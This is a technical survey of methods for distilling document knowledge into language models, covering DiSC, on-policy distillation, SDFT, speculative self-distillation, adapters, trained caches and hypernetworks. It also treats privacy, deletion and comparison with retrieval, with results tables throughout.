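Distillation doesn't always need questions. Distillation via Split Contexts (DiSC; Padmanabhan et al., 2026) trains on the document's own sentences. The teacher predicts a sentence after reading everything before it, and the student predicts the same sentence with nothing before it.

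For a document with n sentences, DiSC always uses the last sentence and picks four more at random from sentences 2 to n − 1. The privileged context for each sentence is the text before it. The loss is the forward KL divergence over the tokens of these five sentences, at a temperature of 2. Using more than five sentences gave little improvement.

DiSC needs two passes per document, instead of the ten it would take to run each model separately for each sentence. The teacher processes the whole document once, which gives its predictions for all five sentences. For the student, DiSC joins the five sentences into one input and blocks attention between them. Attention is the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens, so blocking it makes the student process each sentence as if it stood alone. Neither model has to generate text, whereas an earlier distillation method from 2023, which Padmanabhan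 and colleagues use as a baseline, first has to generate continuations of each document.

DiSC can also miss facts, because the student can learn a fact only if it helps the teacher predict a later sentence. The Tarnfell memo names the Oslo workshop in its first sentence and gives the return code in its second. The teacher sees only the first sentence when predicting the second, so it can't predict "7318" any better than the student can. If a third sentence said "Drivers should deliver K4 pumps to Oslo before noon", the teacher could use the first sentence to predict "Oslo", and the student could learn it.

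Chance also affects which facts produce a training signal. In a document of 20 sentences, sentences 2 through 19 each have a 22% chance of being selected, and Padmanabhan and colleagues go through the documents only once. A fact that matters for just one of those sentences will probably produce none.

The researchers tested DiSC on two collections. Knowledge Update Playground (KUP) has 5,000 artificial news stories in which facts about an entity change, and 500 multiple-choice questions whose wrong options include outdated facts. BioASQ has 3,226 biomedical documents and 209 questions by experts, for which GPT-5 wrote the wrong options. For every method, the researchers tried ten learning rates, which set the size of each weight update. They kept the version that learned the most while losing no more than about 5 points on tests of instruction-following, mathematics and coding. The table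 gives the percentage of correct answers on KUP.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning on the text | 2023 distillation method | DiSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.5 | 36.3 | 32.1 | 44.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.1 | 33.9 | 35.8 | 44.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 26.4 | 38.5 | 41.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 | 32.6 | 28.3 | 37.4 |

DiSC scored highest with all four models, although it still got more than half the questions wrong. It also scored highest on BioASQ with every model, beating the better of the two alternatives by 1.0 to 5.8 points, but one point there is only about two questions.

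The losses of about 15 and 25 points from fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-7B came at the learning rate that taught it the most about KUP. At the lower learning rate in the table, fine-tuning lost 4.0 points in instruction-following and 4.6 in mathematics. DiSC lost 3.0 and 5.5, so its mathematics loss was slightly above the "less than 5 points" that the researchers report in their summary. When the two methods forget similar amounts, then, DiSC's advantage is mainly that it learns more. DiSC also forgets more at higher learning rates. At the highest rate in a separate comparison, it lost 8.4 points in instruction-following, compared with 14.9 for fine-tuning.

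Fine-tuning mostly damaged skills that the models had gained in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Padmanabhan and colleagues compared each model with its version from before that stage on seven tests. Fine-tuning generally did the most harm on the tests where post-training had helped most, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.98 across the four models. On one set of reasoning tasks, post-training had lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 56.5% to 47.4%, and fine-tuning raised it to 53.9%. Training on raw documents seems to partly return an assistant to its earlier state.

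Padmanabhan and colleagues expected DiSC to avoid this because its targets come from the post-trained model. Their evidence that drift from the original model predicts forgetting is weaker. Across the methods they compared, greater drift on the training documents was associated with more forgetting on KUP, but often with less on BioASQ. Each correlation rests on only six data points.

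## Whether the teacher or the student writes the training answers

The teacher and the student both predict the tokens of the same answer, which either model can write. In off-policy training, the teacher writes the answer with the document in its prompt. In on-policy training, the student writes the answer without the document, and the teacher gives its probabilities for each token. The prompts and the loss can be identical in both cases, but the prefix, the part of the answer before each token, differs.

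Suppose a training question asks for the return code of a K4, and each digit of "7318" is one token. If the teacher writes the answer, a single update trains the student to predict "7" first, "3" after "7", "1" after "73" and "8" after "731". If the student writes the answer, it has to guess the code. When its first guess is "2", the loss still pushes that digit towards "7", but every later comparison with the teacher's predictions follows a wrong digit and does little to teach the code. A student that picks digits at random reaches the prefix "731" about once in a thousand answers. The student therefore learns the digits in order, since it has to get each one right before it can learn the next.

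Cho and colleagues measured this effect with their random codes, using forward KL for both kinds of training. When the training text was the correct code, students recalled nearly all the codes at every length up to 128 symbols. When students wrote the text, recall collapsed beyond a few dozen tokens. Length mattered separately from difficulty. Two sets of codes were equally hard for the untrained model to predict, but students trained on-policy learned the 23-token codes and not the 64-token ones. They did learn 64-token codes that were easier to predict.

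Off-policy training has a different weakness, called exposure bias, because the student is never trained to continue from its own mistakes. If a student picks a suitable token 98% of the time, a 40-token answer has a 45% chance of containing no mistakes. After the first mistake, the student has to continue from a prefix that the teacher would probably not have written. Kujanpää and colleagues sample at a high temperature, which puts some errors into the training text, but these are the teacher's errors, and the student may make different ones.

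On-policy answers also tend to drift from the document. In *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had an untrained student answer 1,129 questions about a Wikipedia article. The average loss per token fell from 1.5–2.0 near the start of an answer to about 0.5 by the 75th token. It stayed higher in the teacher's answers. On chemistry questions, the loss in the first quarter of a student's answer was 3.3 times the loss in the last quarter.

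This happens because the teacher has to continue whatever text it receives. If the student has written "Send it to the manufacturer, whose customer service", a teacher with the Tarnfell memo still has to predict a sensible end to that sentence. The memo hardly helps with that, so the two models make mostly the same predictions and the student learns little.

### On-policy context distillation

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, trained students on their own answers with a method they call OPCD. Each training step works as follows:

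1. The student writes a complete answer to a question without the privileged context.
2. The teacher processes the context, the question and the student's answer, and gives its probabilities at each token.
3. The developer computes the reverse KL at each token and averages it over the answer.
4. The developer updates the student. In the default version, the teacher's weights stay fixed.

To save computation, the researchers calculated the loss over only the 256 tokens to which the student assigned the highest probability at each position. If "Oslo" isn't among them, the loss has no term for it.

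They used two kinds of privileged context. For maths problems and two grid games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, they used lists of lessons that a model had drawn from its own earlier attempts. For answering medical questions and judging whether posts were harmful, they used system prompts, which are standing instructions. The table gives accuracy in percent. For the system prompts, it includes the model with OPCD's largest advantage and the one model for which OPCD did slightly worse.

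| Task and model | Untrained, no context | Untrained, with context | Off-policy | OPCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Medical prompt, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Safety prompt, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |

Some of these differences are small. The game tests had 128 games each, so OPCD's lead on Sokoban is three games. The off-policy baseline also used forward KL, so the two methods differ in both which model writes the answers and the direction of the KL divergence.

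None of the contexts resembled the Tarnfell memo, either. One of the maths lessons was that "modular arithmetic often reveals periodicity", which a model of this kind probably knows already. A student can make a reasonable attempt at a maths problem and learn from the teacher's corrections, but it can't reasonably guess a return code it has never seen.

*When Context Returns* (2026) reports a side effect of this kind of training. In some of its 14 combinations of model and task, accuracy fell when the researchers put the context back into the trained student's prompt. Those tests also used system prompts, games and maths. If the same happens with documents, a company that distills a memo and keeps the memo in its search system could get worse answers to some questions.

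### Self-distillation fine-tuning

The method in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, self-distillation fine-tuning or SDFT, has been more successful with facts. The student writes one answer to each question. The teacher, which has a worked answer in its prompt and, for factual questions, the source article too, gives its probabilities for every token. After each update to the student, the teacher's weights φ move a small step towards the student's weights θ:

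$$\phi \leftarrow \alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\phi$$

With a small α, the teacher follows the student's progress without copying every fluctuation. A fixed teacher gave stable training but lower accuracy, and a teacher that always had the student's current weights made training unstable. Ye and colleagues saw the same instability on Sokoban, where accuracy was 18.8% with the current student as teacher and 53.9% with a fixed teacher.

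The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its training data ended. SDFT students got every detail right in 89% of their answers, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers, 9% for training on the articles' text, and 91% for the original model with the correct article in its prompt. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SDFT scored 98% and ordinary fine-tuning 80%.

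However, SDFT and ordinary fine-tuning differed in more than who wrote the answers. The fine-tuned model learned only from the words of reference answers written by GPT-5, while the SDFT student also had the teacher's full next-token distributions. On-policy training did better than off-policy training when both used the same teacher, but that comparison was on a tool-use task. Without the worked answers in the teacher's prompt, SDFT did worse on the disaster questions than ordinary fine-tuning.

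SDFT also needed about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as much time. It depends on a model that can make good use of its prompt. On chemistry questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion. Some students began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text", as in Kujanpää and colleagues' study, but leaving the first few tokens out of the loss largely fixed this.

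### Separating the writer from the loss

OPCD uses reverse KL. SDFT was derived with reverse KL, but forward KL worked best in practice. For learning facts, the direction of the KL probably matters more than who writes the answers.

Cho and colleagues tested student-written answers combined with reverse KL on research papers and biomedical articles. The scores run from 0 to 1 and depend on how high the student ranks the correct answer. With both models and on both collections, this combination scored 0.05 to 0.08 below the weakest method that used a fixed set of teacher answers. The researchers then varied who wrote the answers and the loss separately, using Llama-3.1-8B on the biomedical articles.

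| Who writes the answers | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.324 | 0.450 |
| Teacher | 0.310 | 0.464 |

Switching to forward KL adds 0.126 with student-written answers and 0.154 with teacher-written ones. Changing the writer changes the score by only 0.014, and which writer is better depends on the loss. In this table, the teacher wrote new answers throughout training. With forward KL, training on fresh answers from the student scored higher than training on one fixed set from the teacher, which scored 0.399.

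Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, got a similar result with artificial facts. Each fact was a random table that mapped two digits to a third, and each question required four separate lookups in one table. The teacher had learned extra tables in its weights, so this was ordinary distillation without privileged context. With student-written answers, Qwen3-4B answered 11.0% of questions about the extra tables correctly after training with reverse KL and 54.1% after training with forward KL. Teacher-written answers with forward KL gave almost the same result, 54.05%.

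Whether the teacher or the student wrote the answers may have mattered less here than for Cho and colleagues' long codes because these answers had only four digits. Each digit also came from its own lookup, so a wrong first digit did not change the correct second digit.

Student-written answers did help with a different skill, combining known tables in multi-step calculations. They made the correct calculations more probable under both losses, in both models that Tang and Yang tested. This fits OPCD's results on games and maths, where the student already has much of the knowledge it needs and has to learn how to use it.

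Tang and Yang also tried reverse KL with student-written answers on 809 questions about events and facts from 2026. The teacher answered 84.6% of them correctly. The student scored 11.3% before distillation and 9.6% afterwards.

### Letting the teacher write only some tokens

The two models can also write a single answer together. In *Speculative Knowledge Distillation* (2024), the student proposes each token, and the teacher replaces it if it isn't among the teacher's most likely choices. In Talaei and colleagues' Speculative Self-Distillation (SSD), the student writes by default, and the teacher writes the next token wherever the two models' full distributions differ by more than a threshold τ.

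The researchers usually measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average M:

$$D_{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P_T \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P_S \parallel M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_T + P_S)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and log 2, or about 0.69, for distributions with no tokens in common. A threshold near zero therefore makes the training almost entirely off-policy, and one above 0.69 makes it fully on-policy. The developer applies the forward KL loss at every position, whichever model writes the token.

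Suppose the question is where to send a K4 that has failed under warranty, the answer so far is "Send it to the", and only three words can follow.

| Next token | Teacher | Student before training | Student later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| manufacturer | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| nearest | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| **Divergence from teacher** | | **0.50** | **0.10** |

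Talaei and colleagues used a threshold of 0.30 for a company memo. With that threshold, the teacher writes the next token before training and most likely picks "Oslo". The student then adds "workshop". If the answer goes on to the return code, the models' predictions differ at "7", so the teacher writes that token too.

In fully on-policy training, the student would probably write "manufacturer" and then recommend calling customer service. The loss at this position would be the same, about 3.8 nats, because it depends on the two distributions and not on the token either model picks. The switch affects the rest of the answer, which now reaches the return code instead of giving general advice.

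Later in training, the divergence at this position is 0.10, so the student writes the token itself. It still picks a wrong word half the time, and the loss continues to correct it. On the company memo, the teacher's share of the tokens fell without a schedule, from up to 43% early in training to between 1% and 5% by the end.

Talaei and colleagues tested SSD on three tasks, mainly with Qwen3-4B. The first asked about an internal memo from a fictional company. The second asked about the Wikipedia article on a cyclone that occurred after the model's training data ended. The third used undergraduate chemistry questions with four options. The table compares SSD with on-policy training. "Supervised tokens" are the answer tokens used to compute the loss, counted each time the developer trains on them.

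| Task | Training questions | Test questions | Reduction in supervised tokens | Accuracy difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company memo | 1,133 | 100 | 48% | −1.35 |
| Wikipedia | 1,129 | 100 | 38% | +0.08 |
| Chemistry | 2,674 | 507 | 69% | +0.15 |

Off-policy training learned faster at first. In a separate pair of runs on the Wikipedia task, it reached 78% accuracy with about a fifth of the supervised tokens that on-policy training needed, but it levelled off at a lower score. On the company memo, it ended close to SSD. Off-policy training also takes less time per token, because the teacher writes its answers once and the developer can reuse them. On chemistry, a million supervised tokens took about 11 minutes off-policy and 41 minutes with either of the other methods. For a developer who can accept a slightly lower score, off-policy training may be the better choice.

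SSD's advantage over on-policy training is also smaller when measured in GPU time. On chemistry, on-policy training took 414 minutes to reach its best score, and SSD matched that score in about 130 minutes, which is 69% less time. But SSD used two GPUs and on-policy training used one, so SSD used about 37% less GPU time.

The tests leave several doubts about how well SSD would work on a company's documents:

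- The teacher's prompt contained the question's reference answer, without the memo or the article. As with SDFT, someone has to supply those answers. A teacher with the whole document might also find more to correct when the student drifts.
- The memo and Wikipedia tasks each cover one document. The researchers chose the settings for every method on the same questions that they used for the final scores, and SSD had more settings to choose.
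- They tested models with 7 and 14 billion parameters only on chemistry. SSD did better than on-policy training by 2.5 and 2.3 points there, but the 14-billion result comes from a single run.
- On chemistry, the untrained 4-billion model scored 12.8% with a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer and 49.9% with a limit of 16,384. Much of its improvement under the shorter limit may come from learning to finish an answer in time.
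- All the tasks had fairly short answers. The researchers did not test problems that need long reasoning.

Cho and colleagues found separate evidence for mixing the two writers. Their best method samples each token from a blend of the two distributions and gives the teacher more weight where the models disagree. With forward KL throughout, this blend scored 0.479 on the biomedical articles, compared with 0.464 for teacher-written answers and 0.450 for student-written ones. Their full method, which adjusts the loss in the same way, scored 0.486. Its score fell to 0.445 when they fixed the teacher's weight at its average, about a quarter, for every token, so it helps to vary the weight by token.

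### Effects on forgetting

Training on student-written text is supposed to do less damage to a model's other skills. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that forgetting depends on how far a model's predictions on the new task have moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. On-policy reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers, tended to find solutions close to the original model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the reduced forgetting to the use of student-written text. Using only text the student wrote before training began wasn't enough to prevent forgetting, but using new text from the student at every epoch (pass through the training data) reduced it substantially.

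Both studies compared reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning, but the reasoning could also apply to distillation. A student's own answers consist mostly of words to which it already assigns high probability, so training on them should change its general style less. The digits of the return code are an exception, because the student's predictions for them have to change a lot whoever writes the answer. *MixSD* (2026) addresses this trade-off by taking into account how likely the training text is under the original model, so that learning new facts causes fewer unnecessary changes.

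The evidence from OPCD is modest. The student scored 67.3% on an instruction-following test before training. After training on Frozen Lake, it scored 67.1% with OPCD and 65.1% with off-policy distillation. After training on maths, the two methods' scores differed by only half a point.

Talaei and colleagues found larger differences when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry and tested it on six general benchmarks. Its average score fell by 1.4 points with SSD, 4.5 with on-policy training and about 6.6 with off-policy training. The table includes the two benchmarks where the methods differed most.

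| Training | Six-test average | Instruction-following | Programming | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 72.9 | 70.1 | 34.2 |
| Off-policy, forward KL | 59.3 | 48.4 | 64.0 | 65.3 |
| On-policy | 61.5 | 49.5 | 73.8 | 71.0 |
| SSD | 64.6 | 66.8 | 70.7 | 73.5 |

On-policy training caused more forgetting than SSD, which suggests that student-written text alone does not protect other skills. The instruction-following test accounts for 2.9 points of SSD's 3.1-point lead in average score. SSD also used a lower learning rate, 0.00003 instead of 0.00005, which could explain part of its advantage, since DiSC also forgot less at lower rates. Talaei and colleagues found little difference between the methods when they ran the same kind of test on Qwen3-4B.

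## Where the knowledge is stored: full weights, adapters and caches

Training lowers the loss by changing some numbers, and the developer chooses which ones. The simplest choice is all of the model's weights. The developer can instead keep the weights fixed and train a small add-on for each document, either an adapter or a key-value cache. Another option is to train a separate network that turns a document into an adapter in one pass. The choice affects how much work it takes to add the Tarnfell memo and whether the company can remove it later.

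| Storage | What training changes | What the developer saves | Work for a new document | Removing a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Every weight in the model | A new copy of the model | Training, usually on generated questions | Return to an older copy or retrain |
| Adapter | A small set of added weights | One adapter file | The same | Delete the file |
| Cache | A set of key and value vectors | One cache file | The same | Delete the file |
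| Generated adapter | The network that produces adapters | That network and any adapters worth keeping | One pass through the network | Delete the adapter |

A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Saving a full copy for every document is impractical, so a developer who trains all the weights normally trains one model on many documents.

### One adapter per document

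The most common adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Wherever a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, LoRA uses this matrix instead:

$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

W stays fixed, α is a scaling factor, and training changes only A and B. A has r rows and B has r columns, where r is the adapter's rank. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together contain 131,072 at rank 16. A rank-16 adapter for all the linear layers of Llama-3.1-8B takes up about 84 megabytes. An adapter therefore saves computation but needs far more disk space than the text of a service sheet.

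Caccia, Ansell and colleagues (2025), in *Training Plug-and-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation*, trained one such adapter per document. Their loss adds a second term to the usual KL divergence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{DCD} = D_{KL}(P_T \parallel P_S) + \sum_{l} \frac{\lVert h_T^{l} - h_S^{l} \rVert_1}{\lVert h_T^{l} \rVert_1}$$

Here h^l is the hidden state at layer l, the list of numbers that the layer passes to the next one, and the double bars mean the sum of absolute values. If the teacher's hidden state is (3, −1) and the student's is (2, 0), the absolute differences add up to 2 and the teacher's absolute values to 4, so the layer contributes 0.5. Dividing by the teacher's total keeps layers with large values from dominating. The extra term gives the adapter in each layer its own target, whereas the KL divergence only compares the models' final predictions.

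The method has two variants. The document variant, which resembles DiSC, splits a random stretch of the document in two, and only the teacher sees the first half when both models predict the second. In the synthetic variant, a model reads a chunk of up to 2,048 tokens and writes summaries or questions and answers about it. Both models then process this text, but only the teacher has the chunk in its prompt.

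Caccia and colleagues tested both variants on QuALITY, which has four-option questions about documents of roughly 5,000 tokens, and NarrativeQA, which has open questions about documents of roughly 60,000 tokens. They trained each adapter for 1,500 steps with eight examples per step. The table gives closed-book results for Llama-3.1-8B, measured as percent correct for QuALITY and word overlap with reference answers for NarrativeQA.

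| Training on the document | NarrativeQA | QuALITY | NarrativeQA, with extractor | QuALITY, with extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 39.3 |
| Next-token training on the text | 17.9 | 27.0 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Document variant | 24.5 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 45.8 |
| Synthetic variant, summaries and questions | 27.3 | 39.0 | 33.8 | 59.1 |

The extractor is a second adapter that all documents share. The researchers trained it on questions about other documents to help the model make better use of whichever document adapter was loaded. On QuALITY, the extractor alone scored 39.3% without any information from the document, about the same as the best document adapter alone, so practice with this kind of question evidently helps a lot. Combining the extractor with a document adapter added another 20 points, which is better evidence that the document adapter contained something from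 the document.

The table exaggerates the advantage of distillation, because next-token training there used only the original text. When both methods used the same summaries, questions and descriptions of how entities relate, distillation scored 40.0% on QuALITY and next-token training scored 36.6%. With the extractor, the scores were 60.5% and 58.4%. The hidden-state term made little difference. In a smaller test on NarrativeQA, it raised the score from 21.7 to 23.1 without the extractor and left it at 32.3 with it. This fits Kujanpää and colleagues' view that matching the output probabilities is enough.

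In all these tests, each question came labeled with its document, so the system could load the right adapter. A company with thousands of documents would first have to find the right adapter, so it would still need something like a search system.

### A trained cache

When a language model processes a prompt, it computes a key vector and a value vector for each token at every layer. When processing later tokens, it uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant and the values to take information from them. The model stores these vectors in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the cache takes about 0.13 megabytes per token, or 13 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens.

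Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, replaced this cache with a much shorter one that they trained directly. They started with the keys and values for the first few hundred or few thousand tokens of a corpus, then trained those vectors while leaving the model's weights unchanged. Starting from these vectors instead of random numbers raised the score on LongHealth, a set of questions about fictional patients' clinical records, from 29.9% to 55.3%.

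They call their training procedure self-study:

1. Take a chunk of 512 to 4,096 tokens from the corpus.
2. Pick one of five kinds of general instruction, which ask for a question, a summary, a restructuring of the information, a practical use or something creative.
3. Have the model write an opening message with the chunk and the instruction in its prompt.
4. Have a second copy of the model reply with only the chunk and the message in its prompt.
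5. Train the cache with forward KL on both messages. The teacher has the chunk, and the student has the cache.

Using all five kinds of instruction instead of one raised the LongHealth score from 43.6% to 48.4%. It made no clear difference on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, perhaps because those questions need less reasoning.

On average, the model performed as well with the trained caches as with the text in its prompt, while using 38.6 times less memory. The saving was up to 10 times on LongHealth and up to 100 times on QASPER, where performance was measured by the probability of the reference answers rather than by accuracy. The method also worked on a textbook of Kalamang, a language with few speakers, even though the book's 484,000 tokens exceeded the model's context window. With a cache of the whole book, the model translated about as well as it did with a 60,000-token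 version shortened by hand.

Training a cache of this quality took about 30 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, or four GPU-hours per corpus.

Eyuboglu and colleagues also compared caches with LoRA adapters of the same size. At about 0.6 gigabytes, the cache scored 4.5 points higher on translation. As the adapter grew from 0.15 to 1.06 gigabytes, accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. When the cache grew to nearly the same maximum size, accuracy fell only to 54.3%. But the 0.15-gigabyte adapter lowered accuracy no more than the cache did, and it is still larger than the 84-megabyte kind.

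Separately trained caches can also be combined without further training. The researchers took caches for the annual reports of four companies and joined them in pairs. With a joined pair, the model answered questions about both reports better than it did with only one of the caches.

### Generating an adapter in one pass

Each document needs its own training run to produce an adapter or a cache. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, avoids this. The developer trains it on a large collection of documents and questions, using the same comparison between teacher and student. The student now uses an adapter that the hypernetwork produces, and training changes only the hypernetwork. The trained hypernetwork can then produce an adapter for a new document without any training on that document.

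In *Doc-to-LoRA*, the fixed model processes the document, and the hypernetwork turns the resulting activations into the matrices A and B. Long documents are processed in chunks, each of which adds to the adapter's rank. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the adapters reached 82.5% of the model's score with the passage in its prompt.

On 100 SQuAD examples, the hypernetwork took less than 0.1 seconds per passage and reached 87% of the open-book score. Ordinary distillation with 100 generated questions took more than ten minutes and reached 65%, though the researchers expect it to overtake the hypernetwork with enough questions. Training the hypernetwork for a model with 2 billion parameters took about five days on eight H200 GPUs. In the same GPU time, ordinary distillation could process about 5,500 passages at ten minutes each.

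These adapters can make answers worse when a question isn't about the document they were generated from. The model scored 0.096 on SQuAD questions with adapters generated from the sentence "You are a useful assistant.", compared with 0.201 for the unmodified model with that sentence in its prompt. The hypernetwork was trained only on questions about the document it was given, so its adapters may lead the model to treat every question as if it were about that document.

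Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Reasoning with Knowledge-Distilled Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, use a hypernetwork for a different purpose, which is to let a cloud model answer questions about private documents without receiving the text. For each question, their system, DistilledPRAG, retrieves three documents, joins them and generates one rank-2 adapter. A separate text encoder reads the documents, so in principle the documents' owner could run this part locally.

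The cloud model receives the adapter, the question and a masked version of the documents, in which the same placeholder token replaces each token of the text. If the documents have 900 tokens, the prompt contains 900 placeholders and then the question. The placeholders give the student's prompt the same layout as the teacher's. Without them, the average score of a 1-billion-parameter model fell from 28.3 to 23.3.

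The hypernetwork trained on about 289,000 questions, roughly half of which required information from two documents. It was trained both to produce correct answers and to match the teacher's hidden states and output probabilities. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, DistilledPRAG averaged 36.1 on four question-answering datasets, compared with 33.8 for ordinary retrieval. It did worse than retrieval on PopQA, which tests single facts, scoring 25.6 against 33.0. Training on reference answers may explain some of its overall lead, because the retrieval model was not trained on them. DistilledPRAG also took longer per question, at 0.81 seconds against 0.52, partly because the model still processes all the placeholders.

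### Does sending an adapter keep the text private?

Chen and colleagues tested whether an attacker could reconstruct a document from its adapter. They assumed the attacker had many documents paired with their adapters, and trained a model on nearly 30,000 such pairs to do the reconstruction. On 100 other documents, the reconstructions contained at most 9% of the original's two-word sequences. A stronger reconstruction model did no better. Even in one of the best reconstructions, the dates, names and titles were wrong. The researchers conclude that recovering precise private information from the adapters is extremely difficult.

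The 9% figure only weakly supports that conclusion. The Tarnfell memo has 24 words and therefore 23 two-word sequences. A reconstruction that read only "Oslo workshop, code 7318" would contain two of them, or 8.7%, but would reveal all the sensitive information in the memo.

The test also leaves out a much easier attack. The cloud provider has both the model and the adapter, so it can load the adapter and ask where failed K4 pumps go, without reconstructing the memo. It would be asking the same model with the same adapter as the owner, so if the owner can get the return code, the provider can too. DistilledPRAG's accuracy scores therefore measure how well this attack works. The provider also processes the owner's questions and produces the answers in plain text.

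Other adapters can store exact details. In one test, *Doc-to-LoRA* put a random four-digit number into a long document. The model with the generated adapter recalled the number almost perfectly for documents of up to about 40,000 tokens, though the hypernetwork that generated the adapter had been trained only on this task.

*Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) trained a hypernetwork to make DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, reproduce whole documents. With the hypernetwork's adapter, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of the tokens in unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, compared with 63.4% without it. On documents of 16,384 tokens, well beyond the training length, accuracy fell to about 25% or less.

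This result refutes the general idea that text becomes unreadable once it is stored as weights. It doesn't show that anyone could recover text from DistilledPRAG's adapters, which are much smaller and were trained to support answers rather than reproduce text. Devine and colleagues also gave the model the correct preceding text at every token, which an attacker wouldn't have.

Both hypernetworks are also impractical as privacy tools because they normally need the target model's activations on the document, so whoever generates the adapter has to run that model on the plain text. A document owner who can run a 284-billion-parameter model has little reason to send anything to the cloud.

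A convincing recovery test would give the attacker everything the provider has. The researchers could put a different random code in each of several hundred documents, generate the adapters, and ask for the codes in many different wordings. They would also need open requests, such as "List everything you know about K4 returns", for an attacker who doesn't know what to look for. As controls, they should use the same model with no adapter and with an adapter from another document. They should report how many codes the attacker recovers and how many the owner can recover. If the two numbers are equal, the adapter hides nothing from the attacker that the owner can get by asking. This test is separate from membership inference, which only determines whether a document was in the training data.

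### Deleting a document

Suppose one weight in a shared model starts at 0.500. Training on the memo moves it to 0.530, and later training on the service sheet moves it to 0.550. The saved model contains only the last number. If Tarnfell kept the original model, it can go back to 0.500, but then it also loses the service sheet. Subtracting 0.030 doesn't produce a model that has learned only the service sheet, because the second round of training started from weights that the memo had already changed. If the training batches mixed questions about both documents, the memo has no separate change to subtract.

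With a separate adapter, W never changes. The system adds BA when an authorized employee asks a question and leaves it out for everyone else. Deleting the adapter file leaves the original model. A cache works the same way, because the system loads it in place of the document's own keys and values. Caccia and colleagues mention access control and deletion as advantages of their adapters but didn't test either. Both follow from the design as long as the adapter stays separate.

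Developers sometimes avoid the adapter's extra computation by merging it into the model, saving W + αBA as the new weights. Every user's question then runs through the memo's adapter. The developer can undo the merge by subtracting αBA, but only if they saved A and B. Further training after the merge causes the same problem as in the example above.

Deleting a file also removes everything trained into it. Kujanpää and colleagues trained one adapter for each collection, so removing a single passage would mean training a new adapter on the rest of the collection. Eyuboglu and colleagues' LongHealth cache covers several patients, so removing one patient's records would mean training the cache again without them.

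Deleting a document's adapter may not remove all of the document's content. Caccia and colleagues trained their extractor on questions and answers about a set of documents, so whatever it learned about one of them remains after that document's adapter is deleted. The same applies to documents in a hypernetwork's training set, but not to new documents that it only converts into adapters. The developer also has to delete the generated questions and answers, which contain many of the same facts in plain text.

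## What the student learns, compared with retrieval

The alternative to the student is a model that can look the document up, wherever the developer stores the document's content. Kujanpää and colleagues compared the two directly on four collections from Squadshifts, a set of reading-comprehension questions: 207 passages from Amazon reviews, 203 from Wikipedia, 188 from the New York Times and 209 from Reddit. The passages average roughly 1,200 to 1,800 tokens, and each collection has 1,000 test questions.

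For each collection, the researchers trained one student by distillation and another by ordinary fine-tuning on the same generated questions. They tested both without the passages. The retrieval system gave the untrained model the seven passages whose embeddings were closest to that of the question. Embeddings are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Llama-3-8B graded the answers, and the researchers estimated from a sample that about 2% of its grades were clearly wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

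| Model and collection | Fine-tuning | Distillation | Retrieval | Distillation and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Amazon | 75.9 | 86.1 | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, Wikipedia | 89.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 96.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, New York Times | 87.5 | 93.6 | 96.3 | 96.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, Reddit | 69.8 | 79.5 | 78.6 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Amazon | 78.2 | 85.5 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Wikipedia | 90.2 | 94.9 | 97.1 | 97.3 |
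| Qwen2.5-14B, New York Times | 87.1 | 92.6 | 94.8 | 96.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Reddit | 71.5 | 77.6 | 81.3 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Amazon | 69.1 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Wikipedia | 84.3 | 90.0 | 94.5 | 94.8 |
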